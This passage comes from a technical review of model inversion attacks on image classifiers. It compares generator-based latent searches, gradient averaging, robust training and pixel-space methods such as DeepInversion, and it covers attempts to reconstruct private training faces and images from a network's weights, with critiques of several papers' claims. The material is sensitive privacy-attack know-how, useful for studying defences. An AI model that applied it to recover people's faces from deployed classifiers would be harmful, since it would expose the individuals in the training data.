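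Searching only a generator's latent codes isn't enough to find the right person, though. When the sphere in the label-only search had a radius of 2, the classifier gave the right label to the code at its centre and to all 32 codes around it, but the evaluation model gave the same label only 23% of the time. At a radius of 9.65, which the search reached for 97% of the people, this rose to 78%. Kahla and colleagues suggest that Zhang and colleagues' method does poorly because it looks for a single high-scoring point, which may be a narrow peak unlike the rest of the class.

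### What gradients may still add

The gradient search of Zhang and colleagues is a weak baseline. Chen and colleagues attribute the poor results of early attacks to their design rather than to how little the classifiers had memorised. In tests by Kahla and colleagues, the gradient search of Chen and colleagues beat the label-only search on CelebA, by 82% to 76%, and on FaceScrub, by 48% to 36%, but lost on a third face collection, PubFig83, by 62% to 66%. The generator used by Chen and colleagues had learned from the target model, however, so these wins don't show how much the gradients themselves helped.

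An and colleagues come closer to a fair test because they ran gradient and genetic searches on the same StyleGAN against six face classifiers. They also included the simplest use of the classifier, generating many random faces and keeping the one it scores highest. They measured likeness by the distance between each result and the target person's photographs in the features of a second classifier.

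The gradient search came closest to all six targets, and the random faces were the furthest away. The genetic search closed between 7% and 97% of the gap between the random faces and the gradient search, and more than half of it for four targets. When distance was measured with the attacked classifier's own features, the genetic search came closer than the gradient search for three targets. People preferred An and colleagues' images to the best random faces only about 68% of the time, so choosing among random faces already works fairly well.

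These results suggest that gradients improve accuracy, but the gradient search had another advantage over the genetic search. It switched off random parts of the target model at each step so that no single feature could dominate.

Speed is a clearer advantage of using gradients. One backward pass gives the derivative for every entry of the code, whereas each query to a black-box model gives one set of confidences or a single label. The label-only search needed 10,000 to 16,000 queries per person, and Han and colleagues trained their agent for 40,000 rounds per person. Zhang and colleagues took 7,500 gradient steps in total.

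Gradient descent can also succeed without carefully chosen starting codes. When Struppek and colleagues skipped the step of selecting high-scoring random faces to start from, attack accuracy fell only from 93.95% to 90.25%. A more direct test of the gradient's contribution would keep the generator, loss and starting codes fixed and change only the gradient, for instance by averaging it over slightly altered copies of each image.

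## Experiments that change the gradient and keep the generator

If latent search works by keeping the part of the gradient that lies along the generator manifold, then classifiers whose gradients align better with that manifold should be easier to invert. Peng and colleagues predict this and test it in two ways. They train classifiers to have better-aligned gradients, and in a separate experiment they average an unmodified classifier's gradient over altered copies of each image. Other researchers have since trained classifiers the opposite way, towards patterns that people can't see, and compared dozens of classifiers that differ in robustness.

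The prediction doesn't follow from the geometry alone. The off-manifold part n of the gradient g drops out of the latent gradient Jᵀg. Suppose the tangent part t has length 1 and n has length 10, which gives an alignment score of about 0.10. Halving n raises the score to about 0.20 but leaves Jᵀg unchanged, so a search with small steps follows the same path. Better alignment can therefore help only if t also changes or the steps are long enough for n to affect the search through the surface's curvature. t might change, perhaps because the classifier now relies more on visible features.

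### Training a classifier for alignment

Peng and colleagues took face classifiers trained on 1,000 people from CelebA at 64 by 64 pixels and fine-tuned them on 100 of those people. They then continued fine-tuning for up to 30 more passes through the data with an extra term that rewards alignment, saving copies of the classifiers along the way. They used the Stable Diffusion autoencoder to get the tangent space at each training photograph, which gives a chance alignment score of about 0.144. To invert the saved classifiers, they searched a StyleGAN generator for images with a high logit for the chosen person. The table gives the results for one architecture, FaceNet. Its last column is the distance between the reconstructions and the nearest training photographs, measured in the evaluation model's features.

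| Classifier | Alignment score | Test accuracy | Attack accuracy | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.175 | 96.53% | 77.92% | 1,452 |
| Aligned, copy A | 0.253 | 94.92% | 79.68% | 1,414 |
| Aligned, copy B | 0.339 | 93.75% | 80.76% | 1,408 |
| Aligned, copy C | 0.406 | 91.80% | 69.72% | 1,614 |

Copies A and B support the prediction. They are less accurate than the ordinary classifier, and lower accuracy usually makes a classifier harder to invert, yet the search did slightly better against them. Attack accuracy rose and fell in the same way with a third architecture, IR152.

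However, attack accuracy rises by less than three percentage points between the ordinary classifier and copy B, even though the share of the gradient's squared length in the tangent space rises from about 3% to 11%. The search against the ordinary classifier failed 22% of the time, which left room for a larger improvement, and we would expect one if poor alignment were the main obstacle for latent search.

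The design also makes a small gain hard to interpret. Peng and colleagues ran only one attack per classifier because of the computation required, and the aligned copies are stages of fine-tuning rather than independently trained networks. Those copies also had extra training that the ordinary classifier didn't. A fairer comparison would give the ordinary classifier the same number of extra training passes without the alignment term.

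Peng and colleagues attribute the later fall to worse generalisation. Copy C misclassifies 8.2% of test photographs, compared with 3.5% for the ordinary classifier. The researchers say the cause of this trade-off between alignment and accuracy is still unclear. One possible cause is that the tangent space includes changes in pose and lighting as well as identity, so training can reward a classifier for responding to changes that don't help to tell people apart.

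### What the training objective rewards

The natural way to reward alignment is to average the scores of all C logits:

(1/C) Σ_i ‖P∇_x f_i‖ / ‖∇_x f_i‖

Here P is the orthogonal projection onto the tangent space. This takes C projections per image, so Peng and colleagues replaced it with the score of the summed gradient, which takes one:

‖P Σ_i ∇_x f_i‖ / ‖Σ_i ∇_x f_i‖

They justify the replacement with an inequality stating that, if all the gradients have the same length, the score of the sum is never higher than the average score. Raising the score of the sum would then also push up the average.

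A two-class example, which isn't in the paper, shows that the inequality is false. Let the tangent space be the first axis, and let the two gradients be (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. Each has length 1 and a score of 1/√2, or about 0.71. Their sum is (√2, 0), which has a score of 1 because the second entries, the off-manifold parts, cancel. The proof goes wrong when it replaces the length of the sum with the larger total of the separate lengths, which reverses the inequality. With 100 classes, the off-manifold parts can cancel in many ways, so a high score for the sum doesn't guarantee a high score for any one person's gradient.

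Summing the logits causes a second problem. We can write each logit as f_i = h + r_i, where h is the average of all the logits and the r_i add up to zero. The summed gradient is then C∇_x h, where C is the number of classes. The classifier's answer depends only on the differences between logits, so h doesn't affect it, but the extra training term rewards only the alignment of h's gradient. In principle, training could satisfy this term by giving h a large, face-like gradient and leaving the r_i unchanged.

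In practice, the logits share most of the network's weights, so training can't easily change h without also changing the r_i. The fall in test accuracy confirms that the r_i did change.

The problem also affects the attack. With cross-entropy, the weights on the logits' gradients add up to zero, so ∇_x h cancels out of the input gradient. But Peng and colleagues maximised the chosen person's raw logit, whose gradient is ∇_x h + ∇_x r_y. During this search, they found a clearly higher alignment score for copy B than for the ordinary classifier. They measured it on StyleGAN's tangent space, so the improvement carried over from the autoencoder used in training. However, some or all of the improvement could come from ∇_x h, which raises every person's logit equally and can't help to pick out one of them.

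The measured scores and accuracies remain valid because they don't depend on the inequality. Training with this objective made the gradients encountered during the search better aligned, and attack accuracy rose slightly before it fell. But the objective doesn't guarantee better alignment for each class, and the higher scores don't show that the gradients contain more information about the person. Measuring the alignment of ∇_x r_y alone, or repeating the attack with cross-entropy, would help settle whether they do.

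### Averaging the gradient over altered copies

The second experiment leaves the classifier unchanged, so it tests the gradient's role more directly. At each step, Peng and colleagues made 50 altered copies of the current image, computed the input gradient for each, and backpropagated the average through the generator. One version added random noise to the copies, and the other randomly cropped, flipped and slightly rotated them. The table shows attack accuracy at 224 by 224 pixels for the Plug & Play search with a StyleGAN trained on FFHQ.

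| Classifier and training set | Plain gradient | Noisy copies | Transformed copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CelebA | 86.08% | 88.41% | 91.32% |
| DenseNet-121, CelebA | 81.94% | 85.64% | 88.57% |
| ResNeSt-50, CelebA | 71.06% | 75.91% | 79.48% |
| ResNet-18, FaceScrub | 81.51% | 83.76% | 93.76% |
| DenseNet-121, FaceScrub | 76.29% | 80.47% | 85.05% |
| ResNeSt-50, FaceScrub | 71.42% | 72.97% | 84.13% |

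Both kinds of averaging helped in all six cases, and transformed copies always helped more. Some of the smaller gains may be due to chance. The paper gives three results for the plain search against DenseNet-121 on FaceScrub, ranging from 76.29% to 77.77%, so the 1.55-point gain from noisy copies in the last row is about the size of the variation between runs. The gains of 5 to 13 points from transformed copies are much larger than that variation. For ResNet-18 on CelebA, Peng and colleagues also measured the alignment score during the search, and both kinds of averaging raised it.

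The results at 64 by 64 pixels are mixed. Noisy copies raised attack accuracy in five of ten combinations of classifier, generator and search method, and lowered it in the other five. The changes were mostly within about two points, apart from one gain of 16.29. Transformed copies raised accuracy in seven combinations. They added 2 to 11 points with a StyleGAN generator, but made almost no difference with a simpler generator from an older attack. Peng and colleagues suggest that poor reconstructions are the reason, because altering an already poor image makes its gradient less informative.

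They attribute the gains to denoising, in which averaging cancels the off-manifold parts of the gradients and keeps the parts along the manifold. This can't be the whole explanation. The generator's Jacobian already removes the off-manifold part of a single gradient, so cancelling it beforehand changes nothing when steps are small. If averaging improves the search, it must do so mainly by changing the part along the manifold. The higher alignment score could be a side effect.

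Averaging the gradient over noisy copies of an image doesn't specifically target off-manifold directions. For a linear classifier f(x) = w · x, the gradient of the logit is w at every image, so averaging returns w exactly, even if 99% of its squared length is off the manifold. More generally, the averaged gradient is the exact gradient of the loss averaged over the noise. Suppose the loss contains a ripple sin(ωs) along some direction, where s is the distance moved. Averaging over Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ multiplies the ripple by e^(−ω²σ²/2). If ωσ is 0.3, about 96% of the ripple remains, but if ωσ is 3, only about 1% does. Averaging therefore suppresses the gradient components that change quickly as the image changes, whether they lie on or off the manifold.

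This suggests that averaging may instead help because it favours features that are stable when the image is altered. A fine pattern of alternating pixels may raise the class score in one copy of the image and lower it in another that a crop has shifted by a pixel, so its contributions to the average tend to cancel. A change to the shape of the jaw affects the classifier in much the same way in every copy. The search then follows features that are more likely to be visible and that another classifier is more likely to share, so attack accuracy rises. On this account, the angle between the gradient and the manifold matters less than which features the average selects.

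The advantage of transformed copies fits this reading. Peng and colleagues trained the high-resolution classifiers on cropped and flipped photographs but not on noisy ones, so the classifiers had already learned features that persist after cropping and flipping. Peng and colleagues give a related explanation, that noise lowers the classifier's confidence while the transformations keep the image realistic.

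With DenseNet-121 on FaceScrub, averaging over 20 transformed copies raised attack accuracy from 77.77% to 87.64%, and 150 copies raised it to only 88.16%. Going from 20 to 150 copies reduces the random variation in the average by a factor of about 2.7, so that variation was no longer limiting the search. A useful further test would use a single new transformed copy at each step, which follows the same smoothed loss on average but does not average out any variation within a step. The Plug & Play search already applies random crops, so some of this smoothing was present from the start.

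### Training towards patterns that people cannot see

Torp and colleagues changed the classifier much more drastically. Their method reverses robust training. At each step, it takes a training photograph x of one person and picks another person y′ at random. It then looks for a tiny pixel change δ that makes the current network answer y′, and trains the network to give that answer more strongly. The full loss is

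L(f(x), y) + λ min_δ L(f(x + δ), y′)

where λ is now the weight of the extra term. The first part keeps the network accurate on ordinary photographs. The second rewards it for following the invisible change and disregarding the visible face, much like the relabelled photographs of Ilyas and colleagues, except that the changes are made afresh as the network learns.

They trained ten ResNet-152 networks on FaceScrub, adding the extra term to five chosen at random. Using the same generator throughout, the Plug & Play search averaged 84% attack accuracy on the ordinary networks and 6.5% on those trained with the term. Test accuracy fell slightly, from 95.8% to 93.9% in their main comparison.

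Random assignment makes it very likely that the extra term caused the difference. The five ordinary networks differed only in the randomness of training, but their confidence interval implies that their attack accuracies had a standard deviation of about 2.8 percentage points. That is as large as the gain between the ordinary classifier and copy B in the alignment experiment. The aligned copies shared a starting network and may vary less, but a single run is still weak evidence for a gain of that size.

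The reason the extra term works is less certain. Torp and colleagues attribute the effect to non-robust features, and the networks did become extremely sensitive to small changes. When each pixel value could change by at most a hundred-thousandth of its range, an ordinary network kept 96% accuracy, and one trained with the extra term kept 12%. But the extra term rewards a network for responding to patterns it already responds to, whether or not they occur in real photographs. Some of the sensitivity could therefore be to arbitrary patterns that training has reinforced, which wouldn't count as useful features as Ilyas and colleagues define them.

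The effect doesn't increase steadily with λ. Attack accuracy had already fallen to 9.9% at the smallest weight Torp and colleagues tried, and stayed between 4.9% and 7.1% at four larger ones. The effect also depends on the attack and the data. A newer search that adjusts the generator's internal features as well as its code had an attack accuracy of 18.8% on a ResNet-152 trained on CelebA with the extra term and 38.9% on a DenseNet-169, compared with 79.3% and 82.0% on the corresponding ordinary networks. So these classifiers still contained some information that a more flexible search could use.

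### Predicting attack accuracy from robustness

Torp and colleagues also asked whether three existing defences against inversion work by unintentionally making classifiers less robust. MID and BiDO penalise measures of how much the network's internal features depend on the input image. TL-DMI freezes the early layers of a network trained on public data and fine-tunes only the rest on private photographs.

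A regression predicted the inversion attack's accuracy on 18 classifiers, some undefended and some with one of the three defences. Its four inputs were each classifier's accuracy on ordinary test images and on images altered by attacks of three strengths. The regression had a pseudo-R² of 0.952, where 1 would be a perfect fit, and an average error of 4.2 percentage points. Less robust classifiers were harder to invert.

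Four predictors are a lot for 18 observations, especially when these come from a few training methods repeated on two datasets and two architectures. The relationship was also weaker for defences designed to disrupt the gradients that the search uses. For three of these defences, the same four predictors gave a pseudo-R² of 0.727, but test accuracy alone gave 0.718, so robustness added almost nothing to the fit. Torp and colleagues had expected this and limited their claim to defences that aren't designed to disrupt gradients.

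Smith, Torp and Breuer later tested the formula on a wider set of 32 classifiers in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*. The set covered five other defences, two strengths of robust training, and MixUp, a common technique that trains on blends of two photographs and their labels. With the published coefficients, the pseudo-R² fell to 0.317 and the typical error was 34 percentage points.

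Smith and colleagues suspected that the attack failed on some classifiers for reasons unrelated to what those classifiers had learned. They changed how the search optimises the code but kept the generator and the target model fixed. They recorded the strongest result for each classifier and added a second evaluation model, trained to be robust. With both changes, a formula fitted to 16 classifiers, some undefended and the others defended with MID, BiDO or TL-DMI, predicted the results for the other 32 with a pseudo-R² of 0.740.

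The rise from 0.317 to 0.740 overstates the effect of the two changes, because the second figure also uses new coefficients. Refitting the formula without changing the attack or the evaluation model gives 0.598.

| Formula fitted to the 16 classifiers | Pseudo-R² on the other 32 | Typical error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard attack and evaluation model | 0.598 | 28.1 |
| Adapted attack | 0.655 | 20.5 |
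| Robust evaluation model | 0.701 | 16.4 |
| Both | 0.740 | 15.6 |

In a like-for-like comparison, the error still falls by almost half, but an error of 15.6 points is far from the near-perfect prediction for the original 18 classifiers. The coefficients also changed a lot. In the first study, test accuracy added almost nothing once the formula included robustness, but it has the largest coefficient in the formula refitted for the adapted attack. For most of these classifiers, accuracy under the weakest pixel attack is nearly the same as test accuracy, so the regression can't reliably separate their effects.

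### Stronger searches against the same classifiers

The adapted attacks also test the geometric account, because they change neither the classifier nor the generator manifold. Smith and colleagues computed each classifier's average alignment score along the path of the standard search. The table gives some of their results for ResNet-152 networks trained on FaceScrub, all judged by the standard evaluation model. NegLS deliberately makes the classifier overconfident, and Trap-MID builds in a hidden trigger for each class to draw the search away from real faces.

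| Training method | Alignment score | Attack accuracy, standard search | Attack accuracy, strongest search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.144 | 82.3% | 96.9% |
| Robust training, weaker | 0.420 | 67.6% | 84.2% |
| Robust training, stronger | 0.393 | 43.0% | 63.2% |
| NegLS | 0.216 | 10.5% | 69.2% |
| MixUp | 0.077 | 48.8% | 90.6% |
| TL-DMI | 0.034 | 15.1% | 45.9% |
| Towards non-robust features | 0.021 | 5.8% | 5.8% |
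| Trap-MID | 0.011 | 40.1% | 87.3% |

The classifier trained towards non-robust features fits the account well. Its alignment score is very low, and the adapted searches didn't raise the attack accuracy, which makes it less likely that the classifier had merely confused one particular search. The score is below the 0.058 expected by chance for a 512-entry code at this resolution. A plausible reason is that the classifier's gradient consists mostly of fine patterns while the generator's tangent directions are mostly smooth, so the gradient overlaps with the tangent space less than a random vector would.

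NegLS and Trap-MID don't fit this pattern well. NegLS had a higher alignment score than the ordinary classifier, and its gradients visibly traced the eyes, nose and mouth, but the standard search almost always failed. The adapted search succeeded 69.2% of the time, so the information was available but the standard search didn't use it. Trap-MID had the lowest score, yet the strongest search succeeded 87.3% of the time. Smith and colleagues measured the scores only along the standard search's path, so the adapted search may have followed better-aligned gradients elsewhere on the manifold. A low score along one path therefore doesn't show that a classifier is hard to invert.

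The robustly trained classifiers have by far the highest scores, but they are harder to invert than the ordinary classifier when measured with the standard evaluation model. They are easier to invert when measured with the robust evaluation model.

Across 48 classifiers, higher alignment went with higher attack accuracy under the standard search, but only weakly. A regression on the alignment score gave a pseudo-R² of 0.244 on the 16 classifiers used to fit it and 0.085 on the other 32, where the robustness formula gave 0.598. The comparison favours robustness somewhat, since that formula has four predictors, including test accuracy, and the alignment regression has one. The alignment scores are also noisier, since each classifier's average comes from 450 gradients for only 15 people. Even without these disadvantages, the alignment score would be unlikely to predict precisely how well latent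 search works, because it changes with n, which the generator discards.

Robustness also leaves some differences in attack accuracy unexplained. Trap-MID and TL-DMI are almost equally robust in the table's setting. Both drop to zero accuracy under the two stronger pixel attacks and keep about 85% under the weakest. Their test accuracies are also close, at 92.6% and 89.1%, so the fitted formula predicts similar accuracies for the adapted attack, about 66% and 58%. The measured attack accuracies were 87.3% and 45.9%.

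## Pixel search that succeeds without a generator

Several groups have produced recognisable images by searching pixel space without a trained generator. They changed the classifier, the search coordinates or the loss, and their results help distinguish the functions a generator serves in latent search.

### Robust classifiers

Robust training looks for the small pixel change that most raises the loss on each training image, then trains the classifier on the changed image. *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) trained ResNet-50 networks this way and ran plain gradient descent on the pixels, with no smoothness penalty. The resulting ImageNet pictures were recognisable and varied, even though the classifier was only 45% accurate.

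Santurkar and colleagues started each of these searches from a blurry image with plausible colours and layout, rather than from static. They drew the image from a Gaussian distribution fitted to shrunken photographs of the chosen class. The search then had to stay within a distance of 40 from that image. Each image has 150,528 pixel values between 0 and 1, so the typical change per value was at most 40/√150,528, or about 0.10. Much of the final picture's layout therefore comes from the starting image, and somebody inverting a private classifier wouldn't have the photographs needed to make one.

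Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, started their searches from unrelated photographs or noise, which gave no such help. Using an ordinary ResNet-50 and a robust one, they searched for an image whose features in the network's second-to-last layer matched those of a target photograph. With the robust network, the results resembled the target, even when its class was missing from the training data. With the ordinary network, the features also matched closely, but the result often still looked like the starting image.

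The search was the same for both networks, so this comparison implies that the fault lies in the ordinary network's gradient rather than in pixel space. The evidence is visual, and *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021) points out that it covers only a few examples. Robust gradients lie closer to the image manifold, but when measured on digits, more than half of their squared length still pointed off it. If the same is true for photographs, pixel search can succeed with a gradient that is mostly off the manifold.

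A robust classifier's gradient also reflects whatever cues the classifier has learned to use. One robust classifier, trained only to tell horses from zebras, seemed to associate horses with blue sky, and searching for "horse" didn't turn zebras into plausible horses.

Automatic scores can be misleading here too. The Inception Score rises when a standard classifier sorts the images confidently into many different classes. On ImageNet, Santurkar and colleagues' images scored 259, compared with 233 for BigGAN's and 332 for real photographs. But on the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the images' features with those of real photographs (lower is better), their images scored 36.0 and BigGAN's 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues suggest that images optimised for one classifier also tend to make other classifiers confident, which inflates the Inception Score.

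Making a classifier robust usually reduces its accuracy, but a search may not need much robustness. *MAGIC* (2022) inverts a "quasi-robust" classifier, trained against smaller pixel changes than usual so that it stays accurate. The classifier's gradients show more structure as the size of those changes increases.

### Adding up images at several resolutions

A searcher can also describe the image with different numbers without changing the classifier, such as Fourier coordinates, which give the strengths of waves of different spatial frequencies. This helps if the searcher also rescales the waves so that each step changes low frequencies more than high ones, which is a form of preconditioning. Without the rescaling, plain gradient descent follows the same path as before, because the Fourier transform preserves distances and angles apart from an overall scale.

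Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, get a similar effect by building the image as a sum of smaller and larger ones:

I = ½ + ½ tanh(Σ_r resize(P_r))

Each P_r is a colour image of r by r pixels, with r ranging from 1 to 224. The formula enlarges them all to full size, adds them up, and uses tanh to keep the pixel values between 0 and 1. The search adjusts all the P_r at once.

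A row of four pixels shows why this favours smooth changes. Suppose the components have one, two and four pixels, each is enlarged by repeating its values, and there is no tanh. If the pixel gradient is (1, 1, 1, 1), the derivative is 1 for each value of the four-pixel component, 2 for each value of the two-pixel component and 4 for the single value, so a step of size η changes every pixel by 7η. If the gradient is (1, −1, 1, −1), the derivatives for the two coarser components cancel to zero, and each pixel changes by only η. The smooth pattern grows seven times as fast as the alternating one, and the difference can be much larger in a full-size image.

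The search can still produce static, as it can with an invertible generator, because the full-size component can produce it on its own. Fort and Whitaker say they have no complete theory of why their method avoids static so effectively. The unequal weighting of coarse and fine patterns is probably part of the reason.

The target networks were versions of CLIP, and the search maximised the cosine similarity between CLIP's vectors for the image and a caption. At each of 100 steps, Fort and Whitaker made 32 copies of the image, shifted each by up to 56 pixels in either direction, added noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, and averaged the gradients from three CLIP models. The results include recognisable volcanoes, city scenes and national flags.

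Fort and Whitaker also show results without some of these parts. Plain pixel search gave noise-like patterns. Adding shifts, noise and several models, but keeping ordinary pixels, gave some structure without a coherent scene. The full method gave a natural-looking picture. They report that neither the sum of resolutions nor the shifts and noise are enough alone, whereas one CLIP model is enough and three help only slightly. The comparison consists of three pictures, so we can't judge from it how often each version succeeds. Quality also varied between runs and captions, and some CLIP models worked badly for no obvious reason.

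They also found that the power in their images falls with spatial frequency f as 1/f², as it does in natural photographs. This is limited evidence that the images look natural, because suitably blurred static has the same spectrum.

The choice of captions also contributes. Fort and Whitaker subtracted a multiple of the score for "Optical Character Recognition" to stop the search from writing the caption's words in the image. Without this correction, an image of the word could score as well under CLIP as an image of the thing it names.

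Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (*Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, 2026) used the method to study Gemma 3, a language model that also accepts images. They took the model's internal activations for a word such as "Jupiter" at a chosen layer, subtracted the average for 100 other words, and searched for an image that produced activations in the same direction. They built the image as a sum of 23 components, from 8 by 8 to 448 by 448 pixels. GPT-5 then tried to name what the image showed.

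When GPT-5 was told the category, it recognised more than half of the animals made from layer 1, about 70% of the seasons and about half of the activities. Without that hint, it reliably recognised only animals. Recognition fell almost to zero in the middle layers, though not with another model, InternVL 3. Some images contained written words, and people wouldn't easily recognise many of the images that GPT-5 did. Famous people, the category closest to face inversion, were almost never recognisable at any layer. Wybitul and colleagues point out that the search could cause such failures, rather than missing information in the model.

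### Untrained networks

In *Deep Image Prior*, Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky (2017) used an image generator that had not been trained on any images. They gave a convolutional network random weights and a fixed random input, then adjusted its roughly two million weights until its output fitted a target. Such a network can produce almost any image, so it restricts the search very little.

But it fits some images much faster than others. When Ulyanov and colleagues trained the network to reproduce a photograph, the error fell quickly, even with noise added to the photograph. The error fell much more slowly when they shuffled the photograph's pixels or used pure noise as the target. *Denoising and Regularization via Exploiting the Structural Bias of Convolutional Generators* (2019) found the same difference between natural images and noise.

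The prior therefore depends on stopping the optimisation early enough. With a photograph damaged by JPEG compression, the network had recovered most of the picture without the blocky artefacts after 2,400 steps, but by 50,000 steps it was reproducing the artefacts too.

Ulyanov and colleagues also used the network to recover photographs from AlexNet's internal features. They judged the results in many ways at least as natural as those from a network trained for the task, and much better than those from a simple smoothness penalty. Recovering a photograph from these features is easier than inverting a class, because the features describe one particular photograph in detail.

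In *Readout Representation*, Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025) measured how much the untrained network contributes to this kind of recovery. They added noise to the VGG19 features of photographs and searched for images whose features matched the noisy ones. They recorded how far they could change the features before the recovered image differed noticeably from the original, measuring both the feature change and the image change as one minus the correlation. The limit on the feature change was 0.81 for the first layer, 0.73 for a middle layer and 0.11 for a layer near the end.

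To test the prior alone, they removed VGG19, added noise to the photograph itself and fitted the untrained network to the result. The limit was then 0.32. The prior removes a good deal of noise on its own, but it can't explain the much higher limits in the early layers.

Onoo and colleagues also replaced the untrained network with direct pixel optimisation and report that their main finding still holds. Early layers contain enough numbers about the photograph to nearly determine it, so even plain pixel search has little freedom to add static. A class score fixes almost nothing about the image. The need for a prior therefore depends on how much the target fixes. This is consistent with the failure Engstrom and colleagues saw when they matched only the late features of an ordinary network.

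The prior can also affect conclusions about the classifier. When the original images were random noise, the limit was zero at every layer. Onoo and colleagues relate this to how well VGG19 has learned each kind of image, but the untrained network's resistance to noise may explain some or all of it. With CLIP, the same prior was unstable and often produced a single-colour image.

### Statistics stored in the classifier

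Many image classifiers contain a summary of their training data. A batch normalisation layer rescales each channel of the network's features by its mean and variance, and keeps running averages of both during training. Yin, Molchanov and colleagues (2019), in *Dreaming to Distill*, introduced DeepInversion, which adds a penalty when the features of the new images have different statistics:

R(x) = Σ_l ‖μ_l(x) − m_l‖ + Σ_l ‖σ²_l(x) − v_l‖

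Here μ_l and σ²_l are the means and variances at layer l across a batch of new images, and m_l and v_l are the stored averages. The search starts from noise, adjusts the pixels directly and needs no photographs. The images in a batch can still differ, because only their combined statistics have to match.

To measure the effect, Yin and colleagues inverted a ResNet-34 that had been trained on CIFAR-10 and was 95.4% accurate. They then trained a new ResNet-18 on the resulting images alone and tested it on real photographs.

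| Loss used to make the images | Accuracy of the new network |
|---|---|
| Class loss | 13.6% |
| Class loss, with penalties on roughness and large pixel values | 30.0% |
| The same, with stored statistics | 91.4% |

A new network trained on images made with the class loss alone did little better than guessing, which gives 10% accuracy. Adding the stored statistics made the images nearly as useful for training as real data. When Yin and colleagues used these statistics to invert a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, four networks with other architectures assigned 80% to 94% of the images to the intended class, compared with 7% to 28% for images made without the statistics.

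This is strong evidence that pixel search can work on an ordinary classifier. DeepInversion adds a second gradient that pushes back when the image starts to produce unusual features. The class loss's gradient is still just as noisy at a given image. The prior still comes from the private training photographs, but the classifier's owner has released it with the weights.

The stored statistics cover all the classes together, so they contain little information about any one class. The images also tend to have similar colours and backgrounds. Yin and colleagues suggest that the classifier keeps only the details that distinguish classes, or that starting every search from the same kind of noise reduces variety.

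### Recovering training images from the weights

All these methods produce typical images of a class or match the features of a given photograph. In *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks* (2022), Haim, Yehudai and colleagues instead tried to recover the actual training images by searching for a set of images that would together explain the network's weights.

Their method relies on a theorem about networks with one output Φ and two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1. Under certain conditions, including very long training with the logistic loss, the weights θ approach a direction that satisfies

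θ = Σ_i λ_i y_i ∇_θ Φ(θ; x_i)

The sum runs over the training images x_i, and each λ_i is zero or positive. λ_i is zero for every image except those closest to the decision boundary, so these are the only images the method could recover.

Haim and colleagues started with random images and random values of λ_i, then adjusted both to reduce the squared difference between the two sides of the equation. They also penalized negative λ_i and pixel values outside the valid range. The networks had three layers and were trained on 500 images, either animals and vehicles from CIFAR-10 or odd and even handwritten digits. Many of the recovered images closely resembled particular training images.

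They argue that the weights could contain enough information because there are more equations than unknowns. The CIFAR-10 network has about 4.07 million weights, each giving one equation, and its 500 training images have about 1.54 million pixel values. *Deconstructing Data Reconstruction* (2023) extends the method to more classes and other losses but still uses images of at most 32 by 32 pixels.

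But having more equations doesn't guarantee a unique solution. For a linear classifier, Φ = w · x, the condition becomes w = Σ_i λ_i y_i x_i, and many sets of images have the same weighted sum. Hidden neurons add constraints because each neuron's weights depend only on the images that activate it, but images that activate exactly the same neurons always appear together in these sums.

Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues (2025) use this to construct other solutions in *No Prior, No Leakage*. We can replace a training image x that has λ = 2 with two images, x + v and x − v, each with λ = 1. If both activate the same neurons as x and stay in the same class, their contributions add up to x's, so the new set satisfies the equation too. We can also merge two training images with the same label and the same active neurons into a weighted average.

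In a two-layer network, the replacements can be arbitrarily far from the real images if the training set doesn't span pixel space. When the equation holds exactly, each neuron's weights are a weighted sum of training images, so a change perpendicular to all of those images has no effect on any neuron, however large the change is. A set of 500 images can span at most 500 of CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, so a training set as small as the one Haim and colleagues used can't span pixel space, although their networks had three layers rather than two. Longer training brings the weights closer to satisfying the equation, which makes distant replacements harder to rule out. Knowing the valid range of pixel values rules out the most distant replacements, but not those nearby.

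Refael and colleagues tested whether a search would find these other solutions, since their existence doesn't guarantee that it will. They trained a two-layer network on 500 random points from a sphere of radius 1 in 784 dimensions, then ran the reconstruction from starting points on spheres of different radii. The final losses were almost the same, between 330 and 332, but the reconstructions got worse as the starting radius moved away from 1. The loss therefore couldn't be used to decide which reconstruction to trust. But an exact solution would have a loss of zero, so it isn't clear how close these runs came to the alternative sets in the proofs.

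In a second experiment, Refael and colleagues trained the three-layer network on CIFAR-10 images after adding a constant to every pixel value, and ran the reconstruction without the penalty on the pixel range. With a shift of 0.5, the results vaguely resembled a few training images. With a shift of 5, the reconstruction failed completely. Many of the results looked like averages of several training images, as expected from the merging argument. They suggest keeping the shift secret as a defence, but acknowledge that an attacker might be able to work out the range from the network.

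These results don't contradict the successful reconstructions by Haim and colleagues, who knew the pixel range and used it both in the starting images and in the loss. They show that this knowledge, though it looks modest, was important to that success.

### What takes the generator's place

Each successful search used either a better gradient or information about the image besides the class score. Robust training improves the gradient. The sum of resolutions and the untrained network favour smooth, natural-looking changes, DeepInversion penalises unusual features, and the reconstruction from weights combines millions of equations with a known pixel range. A trained generator is another source of such information.

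A generator is also a much more specific prior than most of these. A face generator already puts the eyes, nose and mouth in the right places, whereas natural-looking frequencies or average feature statistics leave much more for the classifier to determine. This may be why these pixel searches worked best for categories of objects and scenes, and why none of them recovered a private person's face from a deep face classifier.

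Even so, DeepInversion and Direct Ascent Synthesis turned static into recognisable pictures without robust training and without projecting the gradient onto a manifold. A suitable prior can therefore overcome the off-manifold part of an ordinary gradient, even when the search can move in any direction in pixel space.

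## Latent search that gives realistic images of the wrong thing

With a generator trained on faces, nearly every result of latent search looks like a face, but not necessarily the right person's. Almost all published attack accuracies rely on an evaluation model trained on the same private photographs as the target model. The two models can therefore learn some of the same invisible patterns, and the evaluation model may accept a wrong face for the same reason the target model does.

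### Faces that the usual evaluator accepts and another judge rejects

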